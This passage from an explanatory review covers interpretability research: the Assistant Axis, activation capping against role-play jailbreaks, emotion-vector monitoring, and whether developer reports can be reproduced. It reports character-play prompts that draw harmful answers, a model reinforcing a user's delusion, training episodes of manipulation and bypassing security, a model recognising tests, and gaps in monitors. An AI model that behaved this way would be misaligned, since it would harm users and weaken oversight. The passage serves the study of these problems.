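Lu and colleagues studied the Assistant Axis through Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme. They used open-weight Gemma, Qwen and Llama models rather than Claude. They had each model play 275 characters and applied PCA to the average activations. In all three models, the main component ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant near the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is calculated separately, as a difference of means, and points in a similar direction.

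The models' positions on this axis changed during conversations. When another language model played the user, the models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted the model's position well, explaining 53–77% of the variation.

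The further a model was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Other factors also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

The researchers tested activation capping on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, 65% to 89% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores.

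A 60% reduction would only lower a 70% success rate to 28%, still far above the 0.5–4.5% for the same harmful questions when the model has no character to play. The researchers also chose the best setting by comparing many on these same measures, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where a limit on leaving the assistant persona seems most likely to do harm. In one example, a capped Qwen still played an information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

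The researchers also replayed troubling conversations with capping. In one, the uncapped Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user said their family was worried. The capped model discussed consciousness more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusion. These were a handful of conversations, mostly with simulated users, so they don't establish how often capping would help real users. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in a commercial product as an open challenge.

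### Monitoring emotions as an early warning

Reading a direction doesn't change the model, so monitoring is easier to introduce than steering. Sofroniew and colleagues propose tracking emotion vectors during training or deployment. A spike in desperation or panic could be a sign that the model is about to misbehave and that its output needs a closer look. They argue that this might work better than watching for a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations that nobody thought to list.

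In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimates that a sparse autoencoder feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Some of these episodes involved "answer thrashing", including one where the model kept calculating the area of a triangle as 24 but writing 48, because training had wrongly rewarded 48. The feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress, so an alarm based on it would often flag text that looked normal.

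According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic automatically flagged Mythos Preview training transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile. This uncovered episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. A percentile threshold helps reviewers decide what to read first, but it flags the most extreme transcripts even if nothing is wrong with them.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it monitors emotion vectors in deployment. An alarm for desperation or panic would probably have missed the destructive actions in the experiment, because positive emotion vectors were more active than usual before them.

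### Choosing cases and repeating them

These reports cover models that people use, and some draw on transcripts of real work. Only a developer could have produced most of these reports, but the developer also chooses what to study and publish. Templeton and colleagues picked their four main example features because they were easy to interpret, and they say these features aren't representative of the rest. For the experiment on destructive actions, Anthropic tested a large set of vectors and described the three groups with reliable effects, so readers can't tell how many other vectors had no effect.

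Anthropic publishes results that reflect badly on its models, such as the finding that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Deliberate flattery is therefore less of a concern than ordinary mistakes that nobody outside the company can catch. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some graphs for safety and competitive reasons. Several later experiments used early snapshots that Anthropic never released, so even a customer with full access to the finished model couldn't repeat them.

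The Assistant Axis is the exception, because the models are open and Lu and colleagues published their code. Other researchers can recompute the axis and test it on new inputs, which is how they found the problem with using English thresholds in other languages.
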